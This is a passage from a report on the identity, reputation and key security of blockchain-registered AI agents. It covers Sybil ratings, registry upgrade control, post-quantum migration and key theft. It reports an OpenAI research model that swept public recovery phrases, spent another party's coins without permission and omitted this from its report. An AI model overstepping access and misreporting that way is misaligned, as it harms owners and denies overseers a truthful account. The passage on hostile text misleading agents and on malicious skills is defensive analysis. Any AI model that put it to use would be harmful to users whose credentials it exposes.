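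Agents on Ethereum and Base are distributed very unevenly among wallets. Xiong and colleagues measured this with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every wallet holds the same number of agents and approaches 1 if one wallet holds nearly all of them. The coefficient was 0.733 on Ethereum, 0.708 on Base and 0.133 on BNB Smart Chain. Bulk registration explains much of the concentration on Ethereum, where 446 transactions created 15,607 agents, almost half the total.

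A wallet with many agents doesn't necessarily belong to someone padding the numbers. On Base, an account associated with the platform Nookplot received 6,975 agents at registration and passed 6,909 of them on to different addresses. The Olas project's contract holds 605 agents that correspond to separate services. An even spread of agents across wallets can also be misleading, because one person can open any number of wallets to look like many people, a practice known as creating Sybil identities. The low figure on BNB Smart Chain, where most descriptions follow a few templates, is therefore weak evidence that thousands of independent people registered agents there.

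In *From Agent Identity to Agent Economy*, Mafrur and Khusumanegara (2026) analysed the first 10,000 AI agents registered on Ethereum, using the data published with *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum*. Of these agents, 67 declared a service and 628 had received a rating. Only 19 had a description, a service, a rating and a registration on another chain. Ten wallets held 51.4% of the agents, and the largest wallet held 779.

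This sample probably makes the registry look worse than it later became. Xiong and colleagues counted more than 13,000 registrations on Ethereum on the first day, so the first 10,000 agents are mostly from the initial rush. Mafrur and Khusumanegara also point out that a missing record doesn't prove an agent is inactive, because much of what agents do isn't recorded on the blockchain.

OB-David's later study of Ethereum, *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, found little change. OB-David counted about 34,000 agents by 9 June, and 95% had never received a rating. Most ratings came from key-pair accounts, and registered agents rarely rated one another. OB-David takes this as a sign that people still drive most of the activity, but agents can also sign with ordinary key pairs, so the account type doesn't show whether a person or an agent gave a rating.

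The registry has kept growing. Jin and colleagues counted 386,665 registrations on 26 blockchains on 3 August. Of these, 238,206 were on BNB Smart Chain, over two and a half times the number there in mid-May. Shen, Zhang and colleagues count 530,266 on 16 blockchains up to 1 September in the updated version of their 2025 survey, *Web3 × AI Agents*.

These totals come from different methods, so the difference between them isn't a reliable measure of a month's growth. Jin and colleagues took theirs from a public registry service and reported 29,172 agents on Ethereum and 40,591 on Base. Both figures are lower than those Xiong and colleagues found almost three months earlier by reading the contracts' events. A running total of registrations can't fall, so the service probably missed some or counted them differently.

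Newer data on what the agents offer are less complete. Jin and colleagues found that 20,922 registrations, or 5.4%, listed a service that other agents can call through MCP. They sampled such agents on three blockchains and traced them to 605 wallets, of which 445 had sent at least one transaction between January and the start of August. Transactions are better evidence of activity than a registration alone, but a wallet can send them even if its agent's service does not work. The researchers used the owner's wallet when an agent had no separate wallet on record, so some of the transactions may be unrelated to the agent.

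### Fake ratings

ERC-8004's Reputation Registry is meant to help a hotel decide whether to deal with an agent it has never met. Any account can give an agent a numerical rating and label the rating with two tags. The contract rejects ratings from the agent's own owner and authorised operators, but an owner can still rate the agent by opening another wallet.

The numbers that reviewers submit don't share a scale. Xiong and colleagues found ratings from 0 to 5, ratings from 0 to 100, yes-or-no answers, and revenues of up to about $5,000 in the same data field. Some reviewers used the tag "reachable" for a yes-or-no answer and others used it for a score. The contract can return the average of an agent's ratings, and the caller chooses which reviewers and tags to include. If the caller includes all of them, the average can combine unrelated quantities, such as an agent's revenue and its politeness.

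An average is also easy to move. If an agent has *n* ratings with an average of *m*, an attacker can change the average to any target *t* with a single rating of

*v* = (*n* + 1)*t* − *nm*

The most-rated agent in the data had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9. One rating of about −155,000 would bring its average down to 0, and the contract accepts ratings from −10³⁸ to 10³⁸.

Limiting every rating to between 0 and 100 would prevent such extreme values, but an attacker could still post several top ratings. The number needed to reach the target is

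*k* = *n*(*t* − *m*) / (100 − *t*), rounded up

An agent with four ratings averaging 85 would need two ratings of 100 to reach 90. Most agents have so few ratings that one more top rating would lift the median agent to 90 on each of the three chains. Using the median rating instead of the average would make an agent with many ratings harder to attack, but it would do little for an agent with two or three. An attacker would need about as many ratings as the agent already had.

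| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings up to 13 May 2026 | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Median cost of posting a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybil | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing flagged ones | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Among Base agents with payments that Xiong and colleagues could trace, the median agent had received $0.70, about 259 times the cost of a rating on Base. They could trace only some payments, so agents may have earned more. They did not study whether anyone had lost money by relying on a false rating.

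To find Sybil reviewers, Xiong and colleagues traced where each reviewer's wallet got its first coins and grouped wallets with a common source. A common source suggests common control but doesn't prove it, because strangers can share a first funder if they withdraw coins from the same exchange or if the same platform paid to set up their wallets. The percentages in the table are therefore best read as the share of reviewers with a suspicious link, some of whom may be genuine.

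Wallet activity makes some cases much clearer. On BNB Smart Chain, one account had funded 20 reviewers, which posted 21,863 ratings on 312 agents, almost three-quarters of all ratings on the chain. On Base, an operator used a contract to fund 80 wallets, and each gave a rating of 100 to ten agents. All but one of the wallets then stopped sending transactions, and independent customers would be unlikely to behave so uniformly.

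Among agents that also had other ratings, the flagged ratings raised the median agent's average by 11 points on Ethereum, lowered it by 9.1 on BNB Smart Chain, and barely changed it on Base. Some of these reviewers may have been running automated tests or filling an empty registry with data rather than promoting particular agents, but a hotel would learn little from the resulting averages either way.

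Few ratings come with evidence that the reviewer dealt with the agent. ERC-8004 lets a reviewer link to a file with proof of payment or a reference to a completed task, but at least 98.7% of ratings on each chain had neither. On Base, only 6.2% of reviewers had made a payment of the kind x402 uses, though the rest could have used a free service or paid in another way.

Xiong and colleagues found 159 agents with ratings on both BNB Smart Chain and Base, and their scores on the two chains had almost no correlation (0.05, where 1 means identical rankings). The scores should be similar if they reflect how well an agent works. However, reviewers on the two chains often rate different things, which may explain part of the mismatch.

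The overall average in ERC-8004 was not intended as a trust score. The standard includes a warning about Sybil reviewers, and its contract returns an average only for reviewers the caller lists. A hotel that counted only reviewers it already knew would ignore the 80 wallets on Base. To use anyone else's ratings, it would first have to find out which reviewers are honest. The standard leaves this to other services, but Xiong and colleagues found that no reputation system for reviewers existed yet.

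Jin and colleagues counted 527,270 ratings on 3 August. Base had 418,959 of them, more than three times its mid-May total. They didn't check for Sybil reviewers, so the increase doesn't show that more customers are rating agents.

Xiong and colleagues recommend a fixed scale for each tag, a limit on the influence of wallets with the same funder, and proof of a payment or completed task with each rating. They also suggest that reviewers put down a deposit and lose it if someone successfully disputes the rating. Proof of payment alone would be weak protection against fake ratings, because an owner could pay their own agent from a second wallet and post a rating backed by a real transaction, losing little more than the network fees.

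## What must still be trusted without a certificate authority?

A hotel that ignores every rating can still look up the keys of Maria's agent, but it may have to trust others to supply them correctly. did:key avoids this because the identifier contains the key. With the other methods, a blockchain's validators, the owner of a registry contract, a node provider, a web host or a CA could mislead the hotel, in some cases undetectably.

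### The validators

On Ethereum, validators deposit ether and vote on which blocks belong to the chain, with each vote weighted by the deposit behind it. A new block appears about every 12 seconds, but it becomes final only after validators with two-thirds of all deposits have voted to confirm it, which normally takes about a quarter of an hour. Until then the network may still replace it. Xu and colleagues measured 15 seconds for registering an agent, which was long enough for the transaction to enter a block but not for the block to become final.

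The delay matters most when Maria revokes a stolen key. If the hotel reads only final blocks, it accepts the stolen key for another 15 minutes. If it reads the newest block, it might accept a new key from a change that later disappears. A careful hotel would reject a key as soon as its revocation appears in any recent block, and accept a new key only once the change is final.

For two contradictory histories to become final, each would need votes from two-thirds of the deposits. The overlap between those groups is at least

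2/3 + 2/3 − 1 = 1/3

For two contradictory blocks to both become final, validators with at least a third of the deposits would have to vote for both. Validators sign their votes, so anyone could prove this, and the protocol would destroy the offenders' deposits. A hotel comparing several nodes would see the contradictory blocks.

Validators can't take over Maria's DID by voting, because they can't produce her signature. Every computer that checks the full chain would reject a forged change. But validators can leave out her transactions. If a majority of them left out her revocation of a stolen key, the hotel would see an unchanged record and keep accepting that key.

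Cheaper chains rely on fewer parties. BNB Smart Chain, which had more than 60% of ERC-8004 registrations in early August, uses a few dozen validators. Base stores its transactions on Ethereum, but Coinbase has run the computer that orders them, so it could delay a revocation.

The people who use a chain can agree to change its records. In 2016 a thief stole money from an investment fund called The DAO, and most of Ethereum's users adopted software that moved the money back. Those who objected continued the old chain as Ethereum Classic. After such a split, each chain has a copy of the registry, and verifiers must choose which one to read.

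On a permissioned ledger, the hotel at least knows the names of the organisations it relies on. In the network of 25 nodes that tolerates eight dishonest ones, a new state needs 17 signatures. Nine dishonest nodes could sign two conflicting states, getting eight honest nodes to sign one that includes Maria's revocation and the other eight to sign one that omits it. Both states would have 17 valid signatures, and the hotel would discover the conflict only by comparing its answer with someone else's. Nine nodes could also stop the ledger by refusing to sign, and 17 could sign a state with a false key.

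The operators usually have no deposit to lose, but misbehaving could breach their contracts and damage their reputations. The network's rules set out who can admit or expel an operator, who approves new software and who pays the bills. Maria normally has no vote on any of this, and if the universities and banks running the ledger shut it down, her DID may stop resolving.

### Who can replace the registry's code?

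The ERC-8004 Identity Registry at 0x8004A169…a432 is a proxy, a small contract that holds the data and forwards every call to a second contract containing the rules. The proxy's code, which Mantlescan displays for the Mantle blockchain, keeps the second contract's address in a fixed storage slot. Whoever can change that address can change the rules for every agent, while the registry's own address and data stay the same.

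According to *ERC-8004 Upgradeable Implementation*, a document that accompanies the reference contracts, the registry's owner can replace the contract's code. This owner controls the whole registry, while Maria owns only her agent's token. With new code, the registry's owner could assign her token to somebody else, put a thief's address in the agentWallet field, or prevent her from changing anything. Quicknode's statement that no central administrator can revoke an agent's token may be true under the current rules, but the registry's owner can change those rules.

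An ordinary lookup wouldn't reveal the change, but the proxy emits an event called Upgraded. A hotel that watches for this event can stop relying on the registry until somebody has read the new code.

The available documents and explorer records don't establish who holds this right on Ethereum's main network. *ERC-8004 Upgradeable Implementation* names an owner, 0x5472…2603, but lists it with an Identity Registry address beginning with 0x8004A818, which Quicknode shows on test networks, including Base Sepolia and Avalanche Fuji. The official repository's front page from November 2025 predates the main launch, lists contracts without an upgrade mechanism, and names no owner. Mantlescan's page shows the live proxy on Mantle but not its owner.

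Developers who build on the registry have had the same difficulty. In June 2026, a participant in the standard's discussion on the Ethereum Magicians forum asked who had deployed the live registry on Base, and invited its maintainers to agree on an interface for a Validation Registry. Other developers replied, but nobody identified themselves as a maintainer. The participant had still not received an answer when they deployed a Validation Registry in early July.

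The owner may also differ between chains. Singh (2026), in *What is ERC-8004?*, counts more than twenty networks with the registries at identical addresses. The deployment method derives each address from the proxy's initial code and settings, so matching addresses show that the proxies started out the same. Each chain then has its own owner entry and storage slot, and an upgrade on one leaves the others unchanged. Chain.Love lists a different owner for its adapted copy on Filecoin.

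Anyone with access to a node can look up the live contract's owner by calling its owner() function, but the account returned may not be the one that can replace the contract's code. Tesseract Academy's *USDC Has a Different Upgrade Key on Every Chain* (2026) traced who could replace the code of 656 upgradeable contracts. For 390 of them, owner() returned a different account. ERC-8004's published code uses the same owner entry for owner() and for upgrade permission, so owner() should return the right account as long as the live contract runs that code.

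Even a correct answer is only an address. Tesseract Academy followed each contract's chain of control to its end.

| Where control ended | Contracts |
|---|---|
| Multisig wallet | 335 |
| Single private key | 132 |
| Timelock, which delays changes | 109 |
| Contract of another kind | 73 |
| Nobody, because the owner gave up control | 7 |

Eight of the multisig wallets needed only one signature, so a single signer could act alone for 140 contracts, or 21%. The sample came from lists of tokens and financial protocols, so it is weak evidence about agent registries in particular. It does show how little an address reveals, since a key on one employee's laptop looks the same on the blockchain as a key that nine custodians share under a rule requiring five approvals.

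*ERC-8004 in production*, a forum post by developers with a competing design, objects to giving one owner so much power. If a thief steals the owner's key, every agent in that chain's registry is at risk. The developers instead deploy a separate registry for each NFT collection and permanently link the registry to that collection. An early contributor to the standard's discussion had suggested a similar design, in which many registries set their own policies and one master registry lists them.

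Separate registries limit the damage from one stolen key, but they make lookups harder. A verifier must first find the right registry, and search services must watch many contracts. In the competing design, the owner of a central contract decides which new registries to create and can mark existing ones as delisted. The owner can't change an existing link between an agent and a collection, but can influence which agents people find.

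Upgrades also let developers fix mistakes without moving every agent to a new contract. ERC-1056 has no owner who could replace its code, so a deployed copy with the replay weakness in its signed calls will keep that weakness. Giri (2026) reports that Cyfrin, Nethermind and the Ethereum Foundation audited the ERC-8004 identity and reputation contracts. Those audits apply only to the code the auditors read, which an upgrade could later replace.

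*ERC-8004 Upgradeable Implementation* recommends a multisig wallet or a timelock for live registries. A multisig wallet makes it harder for one thief or dishonest insider to replace the code. A one-week timelock would give the hotel time to read the new code before it takes effect and, if necessary, stop relying on the registry.

### The node that answers the lookup

Most services query a blockchain through a hosting company's node, which can return a false answer. The sample code in Singh's guide, for example, gets the link to an agent's registration file from a single server run by Alchemy, the guide's publisher. If the server returned a link to an attacker's file, the code would accept it.

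An outdated answer is more likely than a false one. Quicknode runs an indexer, a program that copies registry events into a searchable database. Quicknode's *Indexer status* showed the identity index for the Abstract blockchain 15,147,240 blocks behind while its status was "Running". The index had covered only about a fifth of the blocks since the registry started on that blockchain. A hotel that relied on the index without checking its block number would have missed any revocation or sale of an agent after the last indexed block.

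Asking several unrelated providers makes a false answer harder to arrange. Tesseract Academy did this for every value in its survey. The hotel can also ask a node to prove the value it returns. Every Ethereum block contains a root hash covering the stored data of all contracts, and the node can return the value with the hashes that link it to that root. The hotel gets recent roots from a light client, a program that follows the chain by checking signatures from a rotating committee of validators.

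For did:ethr, these proofs also reveal missing events. In the earlier example, Maria's changes were in blocks 100, 250 and 400, and the contract stored the number 400. A dishonest provider could report 250 instead to hide her transfer of control to a multisig wallet, but not if the hotel demands proof of the stored number. The provider can't skip block 250 either, because the event in block 400 refers to it. The hotel has to demand a proof from a recent block, since one from last month would correctly show last month's record.

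Few sample programs include these checks, and running a full node takes storage and maintenance. Relying on a provider also reduces privacy, because the provider can see which agents the hotel looks up and when.

### Files outside the chain

The file an agent's token links to can be false even if the token is safe. Suppose Maria's registration file is on an ordinary web server and names the DID that her agent uses to log in. Without changing anything on the blockchain, the host could replace that DID with an attacker's, or show the false file only to the hotel.

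Ethereum's later draft of ERC-8004 lets reviewers publish a hash of a feedback file, so readers can tell if the file changes. The draft has no equivalent field for the registration file. Maria could store a hash in her token's optional data, but the hotel would have to know where to find it. An IPFS link avoids this problem because it already contains a hash.

That protection works only if the reader's software checks the hash. Many programs download IPFS files through a gateway, a web server that fetches them from the network, and the gateway's operator could return a different file. skills.sh's *Security Audit* (2026) describes an ERC-8004 tool for AI agents that downloads files over the web or through the ipfs.io gateway without validating their contents beyond ordinary parsing. The tool can send blockchain transactions, but it doesn't tell the agent to ignore malicious instructions in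 a file. The audit nevertheless gave it the risk level "safe".

Missing or unusable files are common. Xiong and colleagues found a file in the required format for 83.3% of agents on BNB Smart Chain, but only 29.3% on Ethereum and 26.9% on Base. Many of the other agents had no link to a file. On Base, 63% of agents had a link, but fewer than half of those links led to a valid file. An IPFS file also disappears if nobody stores a copy. A hotel can keep the last version it checked, but must then decide how long to rely on a service address that may have changed.

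### Domain names and CAs behind did:web

With did:web, the hotel downloads the DID document over HTTPS, so it is still exposed to the weakness that DigiNotar revealed. If a CA issues a false certificate for booking.example, an attacker who can also redirect the hotel's connection can supply a DID document with their own key.

An attacker may not need a dishonest CA. Someone who takes over the airline's account with its domain registrar can point the domain to a new server, pass the CA's automatic check and get a genuine certificate. If the airline forgets to renew the domain, a stranger can buy it and do the same. A web host can edit the document. The hotel would see a valid certificate and a well-formed document in each case.

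Certificate Transparency would show the airline an unexpected certificate. It wouldn't help if the web host edited the document, because the host can use the existing certificate. The airline can also publish a CAA record, a DNS entry that names the CAs allowed to issue certificates for its domain. CAs have to check this record before issuing, which helps if another CA vets applicants carelessly. However, an intruder who controls a CA's signing system can issue a certificate without reading the record.

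The hotel can remember the airline's key and ask for confirmation when it changes. This protects an existing relationship but adds a step after every legitimate key rotation. The signed log in did:webvh gives stronger protection, but the hotel still needs the right identifier to begin with.

### A proven key without a proven name

A registry can prove that a certain key controls agent 123, but not that agent 123 belongs to your bank. As Giri points out, ERC-8004 doesn't enforce names. An impostor can enter the bank's name and copy its logo, and the registry will correctly record the impostor as the owner of that entry.

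In 2001, the programmer Zooko Wilcox-O'Hearn argued that a naming system can offer at most two of three things: names that people can read, protection against impostors, and independence from a central authority. This became known as Zooko's triangle. A did:key identifier is secure and needs no authority, but it is hard to remember. A domain name is readable and fairly secure, but a hierarchy of organisations assigns it. The name in an ERC-8004 registration file is readable and needs nobody's approval, so anyone can copy it.

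Blockchains partly avoid this trade-off. The Ethereum Name Service (ENS) gives out names such as alice.eth on a first-come, first-served basis, and everyone who reads the chain sees the same owner. But the contract can't verify that the first person to register a bank's name works for the bank. A trademark owner can often recover a web domain through arbitration, whereas ENS has no comparable procedure.

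Ethereum publishes a proposal, ERC-8107, that uses ENS names for agents because they are readable and stay the same after a key rotation. It also lets verifiers follow a path of trust from one name to another. A regulator could vouch for a bank, for example, and the bank could vouch for its agent. If *t*₁ to *tₙ* are the trust levels along the path, the verifier accepts it only if

min(*t*₁, …, *tₙ*) ≥ *t*

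where *t* is the lowest level it allows. One weak statement therefore breaks the path, however strong the others are. The verifier still has to decide whom to trust at the start.

The bank could also publish its agent's identifier on its website, which means relying on CAs again, or print it on a card that customers collect at a branch. Another option is a credential from an issuer the customer already trusts. Once Maria has checked the identifier in one of these ways, her software can save it under "my bank" and warn her if another agent uses that name. This private address book gives her readable and secure names without a shared authority, but it can't help at first contact.

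The table compares who could mislead a verifier under each system, assuming that nobody has stolen the agent's private key.

| | Who could mislead the verifier about a key | What the verifier would see | Readable name |
|---|---|---|---|
| CA | An accepted CA, or whoever controls the domain | A valid certificate, usually also in public logs | Domain name |
| did:key | Nobody | Not applicable | None |
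| did:web | The web host, whoever controls the domain, or an accepted CA | A valid certificate and document, without a history | Domain name |
| Public-chain registry | The registry's owner, if it has one, a node provider, or validators who block changes | An event after a code change, but often nothing in the other cases | Optional, such as ENS |
| Permissioned ledger | More than a third of the nodes | A validly signed answer that may conflict with another | Usually none |

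### If the signature algorithm weakens

All these systems assume that nobody can compute a private key from a public one. Ethereum accounts and Ed25519 keys rely on elliptic curves for this, while some web certificates use RSA. A large enough quantum computer could break both. Google's *The quantum era is coming. Are we ready to secure it?* notes that researchers have cut their estimates of the resources needed to break 2048-bit RSA by orders of magnitude over the last decade.

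Maria could add a post-quantum key, designed to resist quantum computers, to her did:ethr record, but this wouldn't protect her identity. Under Ethereum's ERC-1056, an attacker who computed the private key of the account that owns the identity could call changeOwner, revoke the post-quantum key and add another. The attacker could log in without changing the record, because did:ethr also accepts the owner's key for logins.

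If breaking the owner's key takes effort *E*₁ and breaking the post-quantum key takes *E*₂, taking over the identity takes only

min(*E*₁, *E*₂)

Adding a post-quantum key can even make an account less secure. An Ethereum address contains only a hash of the public key, so the key itself stays hidden until the account signs something. To add the new key, the owner has to sign a transaction, which reveals the old public key to everyone.

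Maria can avoid this problem by making a smart contract the owner. She uses the old key once to call changeOwner with the contract's address. From then on, the registry accepts changes only from that contract, which can require a post-quantum signature before it acts. Verifiers that read the current document will also reject the old key for logins, unless Maria had separately listed its address as a delegate.

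This works only if the contract itself checks a post-quantum signature. If a multisig wallet used three ordinary Ethereum keys instead, an attacker could break the two or three needed to control it with the same method. The contract also must not let an old key replace its code. Checking a post-quantum signature on Ethereum can cost far more than checking an ordinary one, for which the network has a cheap built-in operation. Changes to the record should be rare, so the cost matters less than it would for everyday logins.

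Maria has to make the transfer before anyone breaks the old key, because the registry can't distinguish her signature from the attacker's. She should also hesitate to rely entirely on a new algorithm. Experts had reviewed HAWK, a candidate for a US post-quantum signature standard, for two years before *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, July 2026) reported an attack that effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. An AI model found the attack while working with a researcher. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), argued that this is a good time for AI to improve at such work, because the world is still choosing its new algorithms. A contract could require both an ordinary and a post-quantum signature, so that an attacker would have to break both.

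The contract protects only Maria's entry. Ethereum's validators also sign their votes with an elliptic-curve scheme, so the chain needs its own migration. If the owner of the ERC-8004 registry uses an ordinary key, an attacker who broke that key could replace the registry's code for every agent, including those whose owners had already switched.

CAs and browser makers also face the move to post-quantum cryptography. quantum.security reports that Google and Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, both aim to finish their transitions in 2029. More than 65% of human traffic on Cloudflare's network already uses post-quantum encryption. Encryption came first partly because an attacker can record traffic now and decrypt it years later. Signatures and certificates are harder to replace.

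Size is one reason. An ordinary web connection often involves about five signatures and two public keys. With ML-DSA-44, one of the new standard schemes, these would take

5 × 2,420 + 2 × 1,312 = 14,724 bytes

compared with roughly 450 bytes for the elliptic-curve versions. Merkle Tree Certificates reduce this because the browser can get the signed root of a large tree in advance. The server then sends one signature, one public key and a proof that its certificate is in the tree. For ten million certificates, the proof needs 24 hashes of 32 bytes, and the total falls to 4,500 bytes.

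Google is testing the format with Cloudflare and plans to invite selected transparency log operators to help with a public launch in early 2027, according to Digital Watch. By the third quarter of 2027, Google intends to set the conditions for CAs to join a separate list of quantum-resistant roots in Chrome.

A few browser makers can set deadlines for the whole web, and short certificate lifetimes help enforce them. If browser makers stopped accepting new certificates with old algorithms in 2028, the last existing ones would expire within 100 days. An owner's entry in ERC-1056 never expires, and nobody can force its holder to switch. A hotel could refuse did:ethr logins from identities that still have an ordinary key as owner, but that would lock out everyone who hadn't switched in time. The owner of the ERC-8004 registry could impose a deadline on every agent by replacing its code.

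## How are agents' private keys stolen or misused?

Copying a private key is usually far easier than computing it, so thieves don't need to wait for quantum computers. *11 Crypto Wallet Breaches Cost $208 Million in November* (Rivas, 2026) reports that the security firm CertiK tracked $268.2 million in crypto losses in November 2026, of which 11 wallet breaches accounted for $207.6 million. These figures cover the whole crypto industry, not just agents' wallets.

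An agent's key is harder to guard than a person's. The agent's owner can keep her own administrative key in a hardware wallet, a small device that shows her each request and signs only when she presses a button. But the agent may have to sign while she is asleep, for example to book a cheap seat as soon as an airline releases it. Its software must be able to get a signature without her, so anyone who takes control of that software can usually get one too.

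The agent's machine is also a poor place to keep a private key. The agent reads emails, web pages and messages from strangers, any of which may contain text meant to mislead it. It also runs other developers' code. Many agents use skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts for a particular task. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, point out that many agent systems run skills directly on the user's machine, with all the privileges of the program that started them. On such a system, a currency-conversion skill could read the folder that holds the agent's key.

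An attacker who steals an agent's private key by copying it can then sign with it on another machine. An attacker can also misuse the key without copying it, by getting the agent to sign a harmful request.

### Files and code repositories

The simplest way to give an agent a key is to put it in a settings file or an environment variable (a value that a program receives when it starts). Both usually contain the key as plain text, which other programs running under the same user account can typically read. Developers also paste keys into source code and then publish the code by mistake.

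GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) counts 28.65 million new secrets in code that developers added to public GitHub repositories in 2025, 34% more than the year before. Of these, 1,275,105 were for AI services, up 81%. GitGuardian sells tools for finding leaked secrets, so it has a commercial interest in the problem. The count includes API keys and passwords, and doesn't show how many signing keys developers leak. But a developer who leaves an API key in a file will probably treat a signing key the same way.

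MCP configuration files contained 24,008 different secrets, of which 2,117 still worked. GitGuardian partly blames popular setup guides that tell users to put API keys directly into these files. Owners are also slow to replace leaked secrets. More than 64% of those that worked in 2022 still worked when the company retested them in January 2026.

AI coding tools contributed to the leaks for a time. In 2025, 3.2% of code changes co-written by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, contained a secret, compared with 1.5% of all public changes. The rate peaked in August at 31 secrets per 1,000 changes and fell to 13 by December, about the same as for people working alone. GitGuardian links the drop to a better model released in September, so the yearly average is a poor guide to current models.

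Users have also exposed secrets by making their agents' folders public. OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, became hugely popular in January 2026, and within days GitGuardian found more than 180 secrets in its users' public workspaces. One was an access token for a healthcare company's entire internal documentation.

Some private keys are publicly known because somebody has published their recovery phrase, a list of words from which wallet software computes the keys. On 26 June 2026, an OpenAI research model was working on a crypto trading app and needed coins on the Sepolia test network. Nobody had given it a funded wallet, and it failed to get free coins from the usual services. It then wrote a script to check 362 addresses with public recovery phrases, found one with enough coins and spent them.

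Grigera Naón (2026), in *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds*, reports that the model considered whether it had permission and decided the spending was acceptable because the wallet's phrase was public and its coins were worthless. It left the spending out of its final report, and OpenAI discovered the incident three months later in an audit. The loss was negligible, but the same search would work on wallets that hold real money. Other agents, as well as human thieves, could therefore exploit an agent's exposed key.

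### Malware on the agent's machine

An infostealer is malware that searches a computer for passwords, keys and other valuable files and sends them to an attacker. Hudson Rock, a cybersecurity company, found that one had copied an OpenClaw user's files, including the private key the user's device used for pairing and signing, a token for connecting to the agent, and the agent's notes about the user's life.

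Hudson Rock's chief technology officer told The Hacker News (2026) in February that the malware was probably a variant of Vidar, an off-the-shelf infostealer known since 2018. It collected files with certain extensions and folder names, which happened to include the agent's key, so the attacker didn't need a tool made for agents. Hudson Rock expects malware developers to add features for stealing agent files soon, as they have for browsers.

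A thief could use the stolen token to connect to the agent remotely only if the agent's network port was open. The theft of the private key is more serious, because the thief could sign messages as the victim's device and might get past checks that rely on recognising that device. Hudson Rock describes these as risks and doesn't report that anyone used the key or lost money.

### Poisoned software packages

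Most agents depend on packages that other developers publish on registries such as npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python. Someone who takes over the account that publishes a package can add malicious code to the next version. That code then runs inside the agent's program. It can read the key there even if the key file is encrypted on disk, because the program has to decrypt the key before signing.

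In December 2024, an attacker took over a publishing account for @solana/web3.js, a library for software that uses the Solana blockchain, and released two versions that stole private keys. According to the security advisory, OSV's *GHSA-jcxm-7wvp-g6p5* (2024), software was at risk if it updated during a window of about five hours on 3 December. Cyfrin, one of the firms that audited ERC-8004, gives the same hours on 2 December and puts the known losses at about $160,000 in Solana's own currency and more than $31,000 in other tokens.

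The library had about 400,000 downloads a week, according to CNCF TAG Security's *Solana Web3.js*. At an even rate, five hours would account for about

400,000 × 5 / 168 ≈ 12,000 downloads

although some of those would have been of older, safe versions.

The attack mainly threatened bots and other software that handled private keys directly. Wallet apps that leave the keys with their users were generally safe, because they don't reveal a private key when making a transaction. An AI agent that loads its own key and signs with it has the same weakness as those bots.

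More recent attacks have targeted agents specifically. *首波AI代理記憶體供應鏈攻擊現蹤 npm與PyPI平台遭蠕蟲入侵* (林, 2026) reports that malicious versions of MemOS, which gives agents a long-term memory, appeared on npm and PyPI on 23 September 2026, including a plug-in for OpenClaw. The malicious code ran whenever the agent started or recalled a memory, and it received whatever the user had just typed. It looked for access tokens, cloud credentials and SSH keys, the private keys that administrators use to log in to servers. It could also publish infected copies of other packages, but researchers had not seen it spread. The report gives no figure for losses.

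A worm called ChainDrop put an infostealer into more than 1,300 npm packages, according to TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages* (August 2026). Two months later, Socket's *TensorLake npm SDK Compromised in ChainDrop Shai-Hulud Credential-Stealing Attack* (2026) described a related infection in Tensorlake's software development kit.

GitGuardian analysed data from 6,943 machines infected by Shai-Hulud 2, an earlier worm from the same family, and found 33,185 different secrets, at least 3,760 of which still worked. Each working secret appeared in about eight places on the same machine, such as settings files, build output and tool caches. An operator who deletes an agent's key from one file may therefore leave several other copies behind. About 59% of the machines were servers that automatically build and test software, so the danger extends beyond personal laptops.

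### Logs and model context

An agent can also expose a key without an intruder. Agent software usually adds each tool's output to the model's context, the text that a language model reads before it responds. If a skill prints a key, the key becomes part of that text. The model may then repeat the key in an answer, the software may save it in the conversation history, and any company that hosts the model will receive it.

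Chen and colleagues measured how often skills leak credentials, using a random sample of 17,022 skills from the 170,226 on SkillsMP, a large marketplace. They searched the code and instructions for suspicious handling of secrets, which left 3,156 candidates. They ran each candidate in an isolated environment with fake credentials, three times with an ordinary task and three with hostile text in its input. Three researchers reviewed the 1,427 skills that behaved suspiciously.

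In the sample, 520 skills (3.1%) had confirmed credential leaks. Of these, 437 leaked credentials through carelessness and 83 were malicious. One malicious skill offered weather forecasts while sending the user's credential file to an attacker. Among the careless skills, 73.5% of the problems came from printing or logging data that included credentials. Developers often add this code for testing and then forget to remove it.

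In 466 skills the leak occurred while the skill was running, whereas the others had secrets only in their published code. A user who picked ten skills at random would have a chance of about

1 − (1 − 466/17,022)¹⁰ ≈ 24%

of installing at least one that leaks credentials when it runs. People don't choose skills at random, so the real figure could be higher or lower.

Chen and colleagues mostly describe leaked API keys, tokens and passwords, but they also found a leaked signing key. A skill for packaging Mac software wrote a developer's RSA private key to a temporary folder that every account on the machine can usually read. Anyone who copied the key could sign software in the developer's name. Chen and colleagues tested for exposure rather than theft, so they give no figure for losses.

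Removing credentials from the original code often doesn't end the exposure. Developers fixed 91.6% of the cases of credentials hardcoded in skills, but more than 50 independent copies of the code still contained the old credentials.

### Keys that an attacker can guess

A private key is safe only if the software that creates it chooses from an enormous number of possibilities. In July 2023, two friends found that a thief had emptied their crypto wallets, even though they had created the keys on offline laptops and kept them in hardware wallets. Distrust's *Technical write-up* traces the theft to Libbitcoin Explorer, the program the friends had used to create their recovery phrases.

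The friends had asked for 256 random bits, which would give 2²⁵⁶ possibilities, or about 10⁷⁷. But the program took only 32 bits from the computer's clock and stretched them to the required length. That left

2³² = 4,294,967,296

possible keys of that length. When the investigators set the clock to the same time and ran the program twice, they got the same recovery phrase. It began with "milk sad", which became the name of the flaw.

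A gaming computer can try all 4.3 billion possibilities in a few days at most. For each one, an attacker computes the wallet's address and looks for it on the public blockchain. Distrust estimates that thieves took more than $900,000, most of it on 12 July 2023, though some of the wallets may have had other weaknesses. A similar flaw in Trust Wallet, another wallet program, cost its users about $170,000. According to OSV's *CVE-2023-39910*, the developers of Libbitcoin Explorer say their documentation advised against using the command, but others disagree.

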